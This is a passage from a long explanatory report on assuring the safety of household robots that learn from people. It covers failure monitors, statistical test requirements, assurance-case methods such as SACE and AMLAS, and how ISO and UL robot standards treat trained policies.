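One response is to train and calibrate the monitor on a wider range of conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues do this by adding runs with extra objects and reworded instructions. Their method, shown in the SAFECAST column of the table, improved on SAFE in all four of their comparisons, two physical and two simulated. But with π0 on the physical arm, it scored lower than the constant alarm.

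Xu and colleagues also tried recalibrating with successful runs from each new setting, which helped on the physical robot. But to guarantee a 5% false alarm rate in their kitchen, a family would have to supervise at least 19 successful runs there, and they might have to start again after a change such as a new table.

Adaptive calibration adjusts the threshold while the robot is in use. In a common version, each false alarm raises the threshold by 19 small steps and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by one. These changes balance when 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm, so the long-run false alarm rate stays near 5% even if conditions change. But the method controls only that long-run average, and it raises the threshold when the surroundings have become less familiar and a real failure may be more likely.

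The same method can widen the safety margin around a person's predicted position. Hu cites work that does this and newer methods that account for how people react to the robot. The margin typically grows after a prediction has proved wrong, so in a kitchen the child has already been somewhere the robot did not predict.

A conservative fallback does not depend on getting the statistics right every time. In Hu's design, the robot first checks whether it can trust its own predictions in the current situation. If it can't, it either refuses to proceed, as when a car hands control back to its driver, or switches to a more cautious filter that developers have certified for that situation. Hu suggests repeating the check during longer tasks.

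For the table-clearing robot, the fallback might be to put down whatever it is holding, lower its arm and wait until the child has left. The maker would have to prepare a different fallback for a robot carrying a pan of hot oil. Switching to the fallback also depends on a learned network detecting that something is unusual, so the maker would still need a certified protective stop that works when the network misses it.

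## How much evidence would show that a learning robot is safe enough?

Testing alone would take millions of hours to show that a robot's dangerous failures are as rare as most families would want. A maker can reduce the hours needed by using simulation, staging dangerous situations and building in safeguards that don't depend on the policy. The maker then has to explain in an assurance case why all this is enough, and revise it when the policy changes.

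### How long must a failure-free test last?

If a robot gets through a test of *n* hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its rate of dangerous failures is below about 3/*n* per hour. This result, called the rule of three, assumes that the rate is constant. A robot with a rate of *λ* per hour has a probability of *e*^(−*λn*) of getting through *n* hours without a dangerous failure. If *λ* is 3/*n*, this probability is *e*⁻³, or about 5%, and it is lower for any higher rate.

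A maker needs about 3 million failure-free hours to show that its robots have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A hundred robots running day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so the test would take about 3.4 years. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The rule also applies to separate attempts. After Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to refuse dangerous requests, it never handed the dangerous object to the mannequin in 100 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

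One dangerous failure per million hours is also the upper limit for performance level d, but that level applies only to a safety function, such as the protective stop, and not to the behaviour of the whole robot.

The rule of three assumes constant conditions, unchanged software and testers who notice every dangerous failure. A learning robot can violate all three assumptions.

Conditions differ between homes, but 3 million hours in 100 homes means 30,000 hours in each, much of it repetition. All the robots run the same policy, so they share its weaknesses. If we count homes instead of hours and find no dangerous failure in 100 randomly chosen homes, about 3% of all homes could still have one over the same period.

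If the maker updates the policy every month, the 100 robots run for a total of only 73,000 hours on each version. Without evidence from other versions, those hours can show only that the failure rate is below about one per 24,000 hours.

Missed failures make the result look better than it is. For example, the robot's logs may not show that a knife passed behind a child's back. If testers notice only half of the dangerous failures, they need 6 million hours instead of 3 million.

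### Getting more from fewer hours

A simulator that runs 1,000 copies of the robot at ten times normal speed covers 3 million hours in twelve and a half days. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that simulation also lets testing start before the robot is finished and covers situations too rare or dangerous to stage. The difficulty is showing that the simulation represents the real world.

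Three million hours of simulation put an upper bound on the failure rate of a simulated robot among simulated people. If no simulated child ever hangs from the robot's arm, more hours will not show what happens when a real child does. Results can also be much worse on real hardware, as they were for the monitor SAFE on unfamiliar tasks. Developers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by connecting real components, such as the robot's own cameras, to the simulator.

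A mathematical proof avoids the problem of limited test hours, because it covers every state in a model of the robot. But the result applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate. Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining proofs with testing.

Testers can also look for failures deliberately. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that test data contain more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. In its example of a car that must recognise stop signs, testers add fog until the software no longer meets its requirement, then compare that level with the fog the car is likely to encounter. A tester could dim the kitchen lights in the same way until the table-clearing robot no longer detects a child's hand.

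Testers can save a lot of time by staging a rare danger. Suppose a child reaches for the knife at one dinner in 500. Testers imitate this 3,000 times with a dummy, and the robot never responds dangerously. By the rule of three, it responds dangerously to fewer than one reach in 1,000, or at fewer than one dinner in 500,000. Showing this with ordinary dinners would take 1.5 million dinners without a dangerous response.

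This shortcut depends on the one-in-500 figure being right and on the dummy moving like a child. It also covers only the danger the testers thought of. Finding a failure is strong evidence that the robot is unsafe, but the value of a search that finds none depends on how hard and how widely the testers looked.

### A certificate for homes nobody has tested

A maker can test a robot in some homes but has to sell it for others. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to calculate what the tested cases show about new ones. Each "task" in their method can be a whole environment, so for a household robot it could be a home:

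1. The tester picks *n* homes at random and lets the robot attempt its job *m* times in each.
2. For each home, the tester calculates a cautious lower limit on the robot's true success rate. If all *m* attempts succeed, the limit is *β*^(1/*m*), where *β* is the accepted risk that the limit is too high.
3. The tester chooses a required success rate *B* and counts the homes whose lower limit falls short of it.
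4. A formula combines this count with the risk that some of the limits are wrong. It gives a number *ε* such that, with a chosen confidence, the robot reaches *B* in at least a share 1 − *ε* of all homes.

Suppose the table-clearing robot works through 1,000 dinners in each of 200 homes without a dangerous failure. With *β* = 0.0001, the lower limit for every home is about 0.991, so all 200 meet a requirement of 0.99. At 99% confidence, the formula gives an *ε* of about 0.07, which means that in at least 93% of homes, the robot would have a dangerous failure at no more than one dinner in 100.

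That is a weak guarantee after 200,000 flawless dinners. For a family that eats at home every night, one dinner in 100 is more than three a year. If each dinner had taken place in a different, randomly chosen home, the rule of three would have put the average failure rate below about one in 67,000, at 95% confidence. Schnitzer and colleagues also discuss this kind of guarantee and consider it the most suitable when even a single failure is unacceptable. But it needs a new environment for every attempt, and no maker can set up a robot in 200,000 homes before selling it.

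The main method was tested in simulation on a grid with two slippery bridges, on two walking or running bodies of varying mass and size, and on an agent that had to visit some zones and avoid others. The certificates held in every environment and came close to the rates measured in 10 million runs of each. The method works with any policy, however it was trained.

It requires the policy to stay fixed and the new homes to come from the same population as the tested ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the step from simulation to reality for future work. They also use "safety" to mean only that performance reaches the required level, so a maker would have to count a dinner as a failure if the robot cleared the table but frightened a child.

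### From test results to an assurance case

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the machine around it behaves correctly or fails safely. An assurance case has to connect the model's results to how the machine behaves. The University of York publishes two methods for building an assurance case, SACE for the whole machine and AMLAS for a component that uses machine learning. Both present the argument as a diagram of claims and evidence.

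SACE has eight stages. For the table-clearing robot they might look like this:

1. Operating context. The maker describes what the robot does by itself, where it does it and what may happen there. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus whose makers should list children and adults separately, because the difference affects safety.
2. Hazardous scenarios. For each decision, the maker compares the real situation with what the robot has detected and works out where each option leads. If the robot has missed a child in its path and keeps going, it hits her. If it stops, it may block the way out.
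3. Safe operating concept. The maker writes rules for the whole robot, such as "while a child is in the room, the robot shall not lift a knife".
4. Safety requirements. The maker turns these rules into requirements for the parts, such as how reliably the cameras must detect a child.
5. Design. The maker justifies that the chosen design can meet the requirements.
6. Hazardous failures. The maker looks for dangers that the design itself creates, such as an arm that stops while it is pinning someone's hand.
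7. Operation outside the context. The maker plans how the robot will recognise conditions the case does not cover, such as a party with ten children, and what it will do then.
8. Verification. The maker tests or proves that the robot meets each requirement, and explains why the tests are sufficient.

A discovery at any stage can send the maker back to an earlier one.

AMLAS deals with the trained component in more detail. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out its first version, and Paterson and colleagues explain it with the stop-sign example:

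1. Scope. The developer identifies what the machine's safety requires of the component. The car's software must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it.
2. Requirements. The developer translates this into something a model can learn and testers can measure, here an average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare.
3. Data. The developer shows that the data match the place of use, have correct labels, include enough of the rare but important cases and cover the expected conditions.
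4. Learning. The developer trains the model and tests it internally.
5. Verification. Testers who are independent of the developers try the model on data it has not seen.
6. Deployment. The developer checks that the model still works on the machine's own hardware, and lists the assumptions that someone must monitor during use.

The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians.

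AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, so it suits a robot that copies demonstrations better than one that learns by trial and error. Paterson and colleagues also had conventional networks in mind, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models, so applying the method to a vision-language-action model would take it further beyond its intended scope.

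*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to machines that learn by trial and error. These machines produce their own data as they practise, so the third stage yields plans for training, testing and verification instead of finished data sets. If a machine practises in a simulator, the developer has to show that the simulator meets the same standards as other training data. Testers also assess whole sequences of movements, because a movement may look harmless on its own.

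Their example, a simulated delivery vehicle, shows how easily a requirement can be worded ambiguously. One requirement rules out collisions with an obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This probably means that the vehicle may collide on at most one mission in ten, but a literal reader could conclude that it has to avoid the obstacle only one time in ten. A reviewer should send such a requirement back for rewording before anyone tests against it.

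### A short case for the table-clearing robot

The claim might be that version 1.0 of the robot is acceptably safe for clearing tables in homes with children and older people. The operating conditions are a level, dry floor, normal room lighting and an adult in the house. If the robot detects other conditions, it puts down what it is holding, lowers its arm and waits. The safeguards and test results below are invented:

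| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits or traps someone | A separate computer limits the arm to 0.08 m/s when anyone is within reach | Force measurements in 40 positions | Nobody has established force limits for children, and the robot uses positions that nobody measured |
| The robot tips over | Heavy, wide base | No tipping with 30 kg hanging from the arm | Two children could exceed that load |
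| Someone trips over the base | The robot parks away from doors and walkways | No falls during trials in 30 homes | About 10% of homes could still have a fall over a similar period |
| The robot swings or hands over a knife | It leaves all knives on the table | 3,000 staged attempts in which it never lifted one | It may not recognise a knife under a napkin, or a corkscrew as sharp |
| The robot clears away someone's tablets | It moves only plates, bowls and plastic cups | 300 staged attempts with other objects, all left in place | It may mistake a saucer of tablets for an empty plate |

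Laying out the case this way shows which claims depend on learned software. The weight of the base stays the same in any lighting, but the claims about knives and tablets depend on the robot recognising what is on the table, so a reviewer should spend the most time on those claims. The speed limit falls in between, because the separate computer enforces it but needs sensors to detect that someone is within reach.

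The table does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SACE requires the maker to start with a definition of "sufficiently safe" but leaves that definition to other guidance. A maker could therefore complete all eight stages correctly with a definition that most parents would reject.

### What published examples look like

There seems to be no complete public assurance case for a robot that learned from human feedback and works near people, and no public review of one. The closest examples each lack something:

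- *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) contains a full argument, but for a hypothetical robot in a storage pond for nuclear material. It offers two ways to deal with collisions, a physical guard or AI whose behaviour engineers can verify. Several parts of the case are placeholders, because the documents they would refer to don't exist.
- *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) concerns close contact with patients, but it is an analysis of hazards and not a whole case. It takes into account that a patient will meet the unfamiliar robot only once every three years, so she has little chance to get used to it.
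- *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a case for a machine learning component, but the machine is a car.

Regulators are still developing their expectations. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop where regulators and assurance bodies were asked what evidence they would expect in a safety case for an autonomous robot, and whether that case should differ from one for a machine with a human operator.

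Experience in medicine suggests that a safety case can be weak in how it defines unsafe behaviour. Paterson and colleagues describe the use of AMLAS for software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. The hardest part was deciding what counted as unsafe treatment, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work on it together. A household robot's maker would have the same difficulty deciding what counts as unsafe at dinner, and would need to involve parents and older people.

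Another case covered software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During clinical use, people found a hazard the designers had missed, in which the software correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers had to reopen their hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues also list open questions about AMLAS, including how to set precise safety measures for a model, how to justify that the data are good enough, and how to monitor whether the evidence still holds years later.

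### What happens to the case after an update?

When a maker updates the policy, the tipping test stays valid if the hardware is the same. But the 3,000 attempts with knives tested the old policy, and the new one might behave differently.

The simplest option is to freeze the policy, so that all the evidence still applies to the software. But the robot then keeps every fault that families discover after the sale, and the home still changes as children grow and people buy new furniture.

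A maker can instead retest each version. Under AMLAS, developers should repeat the deployment stage after every update. But repeated testing gives a bad version more chances to pass by luck. A policy that responds dangerously in 1% of staged attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. If the maker tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Reviewers therefore need to know how many versions failed before one passed. The maker should also change the test scenes, or developers may train the policy to pass the test.

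Another option is to agree in advance on which changes are permitted and which tests each change must pass. The maker might be allowed to teach the robot about new crockery but not to raise its speed or let it lift knives. This saves work, but training on new cups can also alter how the robot treats a knife, because the same numbers inside the policy influence both. The limits are much more trustworthy where something outside the policy enforces them, as with the speed limit.

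In continuous assurance, the case remains unfinished for as long as the robot is in use. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving specifications version numbers and revising them along with the model, its training data and the evidence from use. Paterson and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring. One checks during operation whether the component meets its requirements and switches to a fallback if it doesn't. The other checks whether the requirements themselves still make sense, as in the prostate cancer example.

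Evidence from use accumulates quickly. A fleet of 100,000 robots working eight hours a day covers 3 million hours in less than four days. But families would be exposed to the very risk being measured. Releasing each version to 100 homes first, then to 1,000, would expose fewer people to a bad update, though it would catch common faults much better than rare ones.

The problem is hardest if each robot keeps learning in its own home. Eder and colleagues argued in 2014 that every newly taught task needs its own safety assurance, as does the teaching itself. They proposed checking the robot's behaviour while it works, which would help with requirements on distance and speed, but not with requirements that nobody can write down precisely. The fleet's 100,000 robots would also end up with different policies, so a year without accidents in one home would be weaker evidence that the robot in another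 home is safe.

For a household robot, the most defensible approach is probably to freeze the policy between releases, enforce the most important limits outside the policy, and test each new version afresh before releasing it gradually. The robot would learn more slowly, but its maker would know which policy the evidence applied to.

### Can a well-written case hide ignorance?

A maker can fill in every box of an assurance diagram without knowing whether the robot is safe. SACE's standard argument includes the claim that the maker has identified all the hazardous scenarios, which nobody can prove for a kitchen. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a complex, open environment has too many scenarios to list. The people who write the case usually work for the maker, so they have a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when they find it. Ready-made argument patterns can make this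 worse. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

One reply is that gaps in the evidence are harder to see with the alternatives. A success rate of 95% gives a critic nothing to examine, while the placeholders in the nuclear example show exactly which documents are missing. The methods also include some protection against wishful thinking. SACE marks where the maker must argue separately that the evidence is trustworthy. It also suggests having an independent expert review the list of hazards and comparing the expected scenarios with records from machines in use.

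These measures work well for gaps that a careful reader can spot, but less well for hazards that nobody has imagined, such as the incomplete tissue marking, which was discovered only in use. They also require a reviewer who can see both failed and successful tests and has the power to refuse approval. Such a reviewer could ask the maker which test result would have made it withdraw the claim about knives. If the maker cannot name one, the 3,000 staged attempts did not really test that claim.

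## What do the standards bodies certify?

Standards bodies write requirements for robots, and separate companies test robots against them and issue certificates. For robots that learn from people, a certificate mostly covers the machine and its safety functions. None of the main robot standards seems to set a minimum requirement for how well a trained policy chooses actions.

### Who writes the rules and who checks them

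The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committee 299 writes the international robot standards, and working groups of experts do most of the drafting. Novanta, a robot component supplier that belongs to one of these groups, describes the process in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. The group agrees on a first draft, the committee reviews it, ISO's wider membership comments and votes, and ISO publishes the result. The latest revision of the main factory standard took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

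ISO publishes several kinds of document, and not all of them set requirements. An international standard contains requirements, marked with "shall", and recommendations, marked with "should". A technical specification can also contain requirements, but ISO publishes it while the subject is still developing. A technical report only gives information, so a robot cannot pass or fail it.

Robot makers don't have to follow any of these documents unless a law or a customer requires it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a humanoid conference in early 2026 that standards are not law but that market pressure forces companies to follow them. According to ZDNet Korea, she said a company has little choice if a customer or regulator asks for certification.

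The maker then usually hires a testing company, such as SGS, TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions. A buyer has to check which documents the resulting certificate names, because "safety certified" could refer to the battery, the protective stop or the whole arm.

### Factories

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has two parts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as an incomplete machine, since an arm needs a gripper and a task before it can do useful work. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, called a robot cell, from installation to dismantling. Nelson Shea explains that a robot cell doesn't need a fence. Laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

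The revision lengthened Part 1 from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223, according to ANSI, the American standards body. The US edition, R15.06-2025, has 374 pages. Robotics & Automation News (2025) lists its main changes, which include clearer requirements for safety functions, new classes of robot with matching test methods, and guidance on cybersecurity and collaborative applications. Nothing on the list concerns machine learning. An assessor can probably treat a trained policy on a factory arm like any other program that the safety functions have to limit.

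This works reasonably well in a factory, where the assessor knows which tool the arm holds and who may come near it. ISO limits Part 1 to industrial environments and excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public.

Robots that move around a factory need further rules, which in the United States are in the R15.08 series. A3 completed the series in September 2026 with a part on the daily responsibilities of companies that use these robots, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

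### Shops, homes and care settings

ISO 13482 is the international standard for robots that serve people outside industry. The current edition, from 2014, focuses on three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry a person. Our table-clearing robot would be a mobile servant.

ISO has been revising this edition for years. It registered the final draft of the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for approval in July 2025. The draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026, and ISO doesn't seem to have published it since. The new edition will cover robots for both personal and professional services, so a robot that stocks shelves in a shop would fit more naturally than it does now. A draft that ISO circulated for a vote in 2024 drops the clauses on carrying people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and using lifts.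 It excludes toys, medical devices, and the common types of cleaning robot and lawn mower, which have their own standards.

The most relevant clause for a trained policy is 4.12, "Autonomous decisions and actions". It has subclauses on safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification, and takes up at most two of the draft's more than 120 pages. BSI, the British standards body, published a consumer guide to the 2014 edition that already lists incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards a maker should identify. The maker of the table-clearing robot should therefore consider that the robot might hand the child a knife.

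A separate technical report describes test methods for ISO 13482, but ISO says the manufacturer decides which tests the robot needs and how demanding they should be, based on its own risk assessment. The manufacturer may also decide that other tests are acceptable.

The 2024 draft refers to more than 40 other standards that makers need in order to apply it. They cover subjects as varied as lithium batteries and salt-spray corrosion, but none covers AI. A footnote to two of them requires makers to consider whether their data suit the robot's intended users, especially children and older people. One is the standard for placing safeguards, which uses assumptions about how fast people approach. The footnote is sensible, but it leaves makers to find better data, and hardly any exist for contact limits.

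North America also has UL 3300, a standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It comes from product safety, a field mainly concerned with fire, electric shock and mechanical injury. A UL 3300 certificate would be useful evidence that the table-clearing robot's charger and motors are safe, but weak evidence that the robot makes safe decisions.

### Robots that need power to stay upright

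More than 120 experts from 17 countries are developing a third international standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots with actively controlled stability, including walking humanoids. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and the committee was reviewing a first full draft in June 2026. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, which she calls fast for a standard.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control. The robot that kicked a girl at the museum in Xiangyang would probably have been outside the scope on both counts. A second part, on integrating these robots into a particular job, is a separate project.

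| Document | Where it applies | Relevance to a trained policy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 (US edition R15.06-2025) | Industrial sites | Safety functions limit what the policy can do | In force |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Maker assesses the risk of wrong decisions | In force |
| ISO 13482, revised | Personal and professional services | Has a clause on autonomous decisions | Final draft in June 2026 |
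| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Intended to leave room for AI-driven control | Committee draft in June 2026, publication expected in 2028 |
| UL 3300 | Service and entertainment robots in North America | Mainly covers fire, shock and mechanical hazards | In force |

### One humanoid in three places

Suppose a company buys a walking humanoid with two arms and first puts it to work in a car factory. It isn't obvious that ISO 10218 applies. In a reader comment on The Robot Report's article, Akshay Chalana writes that the previous edition excluded robots on mobile platforms, while the new one excludes only the hazards of their mobility. On this reading, the standard covers the humanoid's arms but not the hazards of its walking. In the United States, R15.08 could fill part of the gap. Prather and Keller (2025) write in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the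 report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, that R15.08 would class a humanoid that moves like a person as a "Type C" mobile manipulator. But they add that this classification is based only on the robot's physical structure. There will be no rules written specifically for machines that can fall over until ISO 25785-1 is published.

The company then moves the humanoid to a shop. In a stockroom closed to customers, it is arguably still in an industrial environment. When it walks onto the sales floor, ISO 13482 applies instead of ISO 10218, and ISO 25785-1 would not apply either. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 covers any robot with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope, so a maker that advertises the humanoid for both factories and shops would have to meet that standard from the start.

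Finally, an employee takes the humanoid home. ISO 13482 still applies, and so does UL 3300 if a retailer or authority asks for it, but the people near the robot now include a toddler who may hold on to its leg. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 addresses falls in clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision. If the robot also helped someone recover from a stroke, it might count as a medical device, which ISO 13482 does not cover.

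Some of the safety evidence for a factory humanoid could still apply in a home. If a laboratory has graded the robot's protective stop under ISO 13849, the grade still applies to the stop's electronics. The factory's assessment of the task, the tools and the trained workers would be almost no use there. ISO is also preparing a standard with safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which had reached a working draft by April 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*. It could reduce duplicate work for makers, but they would still need to account for the differences between car workers and toddlers.

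### AI inside and alongside safety functions

The robot standards rely on functional safety, a broader discipline for control systems that have to work when someone is in danger. Its basic standard is IEC 61508. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, notes that the standard takes a probabilistic approach to failure and that there was little guidance on how to specify, design or verify AI for these control systems.

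AI is a poor fit for this kind of certification. Suppose the table-clearing robot uses a trained network to detect people and trigger its protective stop. Engineers can measure how quickly the relays in an ordinary stop circuit wear out by testing thousands of identical ones. A network doesn't wear out, but it may work perfectly for a year and then miss a child in a striped pyjama top every time she comes near. Reviewers also can't check its code for this fault the way they could with ordinary software.

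Performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the network makes one decision a second and any miss is dangerous, it must miss a person less than once in 3.6 billion decisions. A network that is right 99.9% of the time would miss one in a thousand. This rough comparison is too harsh, because missing a person in one image rarely matters when the next image arrives a second later. But if the network missed the child because of her pyjamas, it will probably miss her in the next image too.

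ISO and its sister organisation IEC published a technical report on the problem, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It considers three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet:

- AI inside the safety function. A trained network spots the child's hand and stops the arm.
- A conventional safety function around an AI system. A laser scanner stops the arm when anything comes too close, whatever the policy is trying to do.
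- AI as a tool for engineers. A model helps to design the program that carries out the stop.

These uses need very different evidence. For the first, someone has to show that the network itself is reliable enough. For the second, it is enough to show that the scanner and brakes work and that stopping is safe, however unpredictable the policy is.

TR 5469 is only a technical report. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), it aims to make developers aware of the risks, the available methods and their possible limits. A maker can follow the report's advice but cannot get a network certified against it.

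The next step is a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts. The first sets requirements for the same three uses and, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 1*, is meant to work with existing functional safety standards. The second gives guidance and the third gives examples. Comments on a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Once the first part is published, assessors will have written requirements for a trained network that triggers a protective stop, but they will still need somebody to specify which people the network has to detect, in what conditions and how reliably.

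For now, most makers certify a conventional safety function and leave the learned policy uncertified. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* recommends a version of this approach in which the underlying safety system behaves predictably even when the AI's perception fails. Like the limits on force and speed, this approach protects people from collisions but not from semantic hazards.

### What one certificate covers

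In February 2026 the Californian company Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a certificate for its MR-1, an industrial arm that works without a fence. The arm can lift 5 kg, reach 90 cm and move at up to 10 metres per second. Its sensors detect nearby objects, and the robot adjusts its speed in response. SGS Fimko, the Finnish branch of the testing company SGS, issued the certificate for ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1.

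The certificate is valuable evidence because people near the arm depend on its sensors and the stop to keep them safe. The arm can cross its whole reach in less than a tenth of a second, and at full speed it is far too fast for safe contact. According to Mantis, the certificate covers 47 safety functions, all at performance level d, while the most common robots have 17.

Having more safety functions does not by itself make a robot safer. Level d applies to each function separately. If all 47 failed independently, at rates within the range for that level, we would expect a dangerous failure in one of them every 2.4 to 24 years of continuous running. Many of the functions probably share sensors and processors, so they would not fail independently. Buyers would learn more from how far away the robot detects a hand and how quickly it then stops, but neither figure is in the announcement.

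Several things fall outside the two standards that Mantis names:

- The finished application. ISO 10218-1 covers the arm, so whoever adds a gripper and a task still has to assess the result under Part 2.
- The quality of the robot's decisions. Mantis advertises the MR-1 with the term "Physical AI", but neither standard grades how well a robot chooses what to do.
- Use among the public. The company presents its technology as a foundation for humanoids and, eventually, robots in homes. The certificate is for an industrial arm and says nothing about how the technology would perform around children.

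It is also unclear from the announcement whether the sensors that detect people use a trained network. If they do, this would be an important example of a certified safety function that uses AI, and other makers would want to know how SGS Fimko assessed it. If they use conventional distance measurement, the certificate is an example of the usual approach, which is to keep AI out of the safety function.

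### What the IEEE study group found

The IEEE study group concluded that extending existing standards would not be enough for humanoids. Its report covers classification, stability and interaction with people.

On classification, the group decided not to define "humanoid" at all. A strict definition would exclude robots for lacking a head or a second leg, and a loose one would include almost anything with a face. ISO's committee reached a similar conclusion, which is why ISO 25785-1 covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced, including four-legged ones. Prather and Keller's report suggests describing all robots by what they can do, and gives example scales that start at 0:

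| Feature | Table-clearing robot | Walking humanoid with two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 1: stays upright when switched off | 3: balances by stepping |
| Handling objects | 2: one arm with at least three joints | 4: two arms that share part of their workspace |
| Physical means of interacting with people | 3: camera and microphone | 4: hands or a head made for physical interaction |

Other scales could describe how a robot behaves when someone presses its emergency stop, or how well it adapts to a heavy load. A scheme like this would help a buyer quickly see that the humanoid might fall when it loses power. But the levels describe abilities, so a robot at level 4 may be more or less safe than one at level 1.

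The group considers stability the biggest barrier to using humanoids widely. Most robot standards are written for machines that stand still when they are off. The humanoids in the group's database weigh 66 kg on average, and all but two makers cover them in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. The report proposes that ASTM develop test methods, IEEE define measures of performance, and ISO set the safety limits. That division makes sense, but a usable standard would depend on all three finishing their part.

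The report warns that a human shape encourages people to trust a robot too much and to expect it to understand them. An older person, for example, might lean on a humanoid as they would on a nurse. Force measurements do not detect this kind of risk, and the report calls for new guidance on it.

The report's assessment of homes is less convincing. The main risks it lists for general home assistants are privacy and cybersecurity, overreliance, and poor performance in cluttered rooms. It lists physical safety separately, under robots that support older people or look after children. Our table-clearing robot is a general home assistant with a child and an older person in the room, so a maker who read only the first category would underestimate the danger. Elsewhere, the report warns that a collapsing humanoid could trap a toddler or an older person.

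### Does the new service robot standard avoid the hardest problem?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) that the revised ISO 13482 treats safety too much as a property of the machine. People change their behaviour in response to a robot, and the robot then reacts to that change. For example, an older person might step left to let a table-clearing robot pass just as it turns left to go round him, and they collide even though each made a reasonable move.

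Lee accepts that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but he objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise between people and robots. He also rejects limiting robots to well-defined conditions as a remedy, because homes normally have children, visitors, pets and clutter.

Lee also objects that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the working groups that write the standards. A standard has to assume something about how people walk, react and judge risk. If the groups base those assumptions on healthy engineers, a robot could meet the standard and still move too abruptly for someone with Parkinson's disease.

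Lee seems largely right about autonomous decisions. Makers must verify these decisions but have wide freedom to choose the tests, so two makers could use completely different tests and both claim to comply. But part of the criticism is misplaced. Enforcement is up to governments, courts and customers, not ISO committees. The 2024 draft also contains binding requirements for the performance of safety functions, and test methods for ISO 13482 have existed for years.

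The committees have good reasons to work by consensus. Franklin argues that an open, consensus-based process produces rules that many countries can adopt, which saves makers from redesigning a robot for each market. India, for instance, adopted TR 5469 without changes (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024). A strict rule that half the countries rejected might protect fewer people than a weaker one that all of them used. But consensus is easiest to reach on subjects that the participants already understand, such as brakes and batteries. Taking part also requires time and money, which a company can spare more easily than a group of care-home residents can.

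According to Novanta, the working group on balancing robots wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, because AI-driven control is changing quickly. If the ISO 13482 committee had written detailed rules for robot software in 2014, those rules would describe programs that few developers of home robots would choose today. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, according to Franklin, while a robot maker may replace a robot's control policy every month.

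However, a standard that defines outcomes needs outcomes that someone can measure. Staying upright after a push of a stated force is measurable, unlike "makes no harmful decisions." A committee could make some harmful decisions measurable without mentioning neural networks, for example by requiring that a home robot refuse to pass sharp objects to a child-sized dummy in a stated number of staged attempts. Chen and colleagues have already run a similar test. The committee would have to agree on which objects count as sharp, how the dummy should move and how many failures to allow. Lee's question about who gets to decide would apply to each choice.

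## What does the law demand before and after sale?

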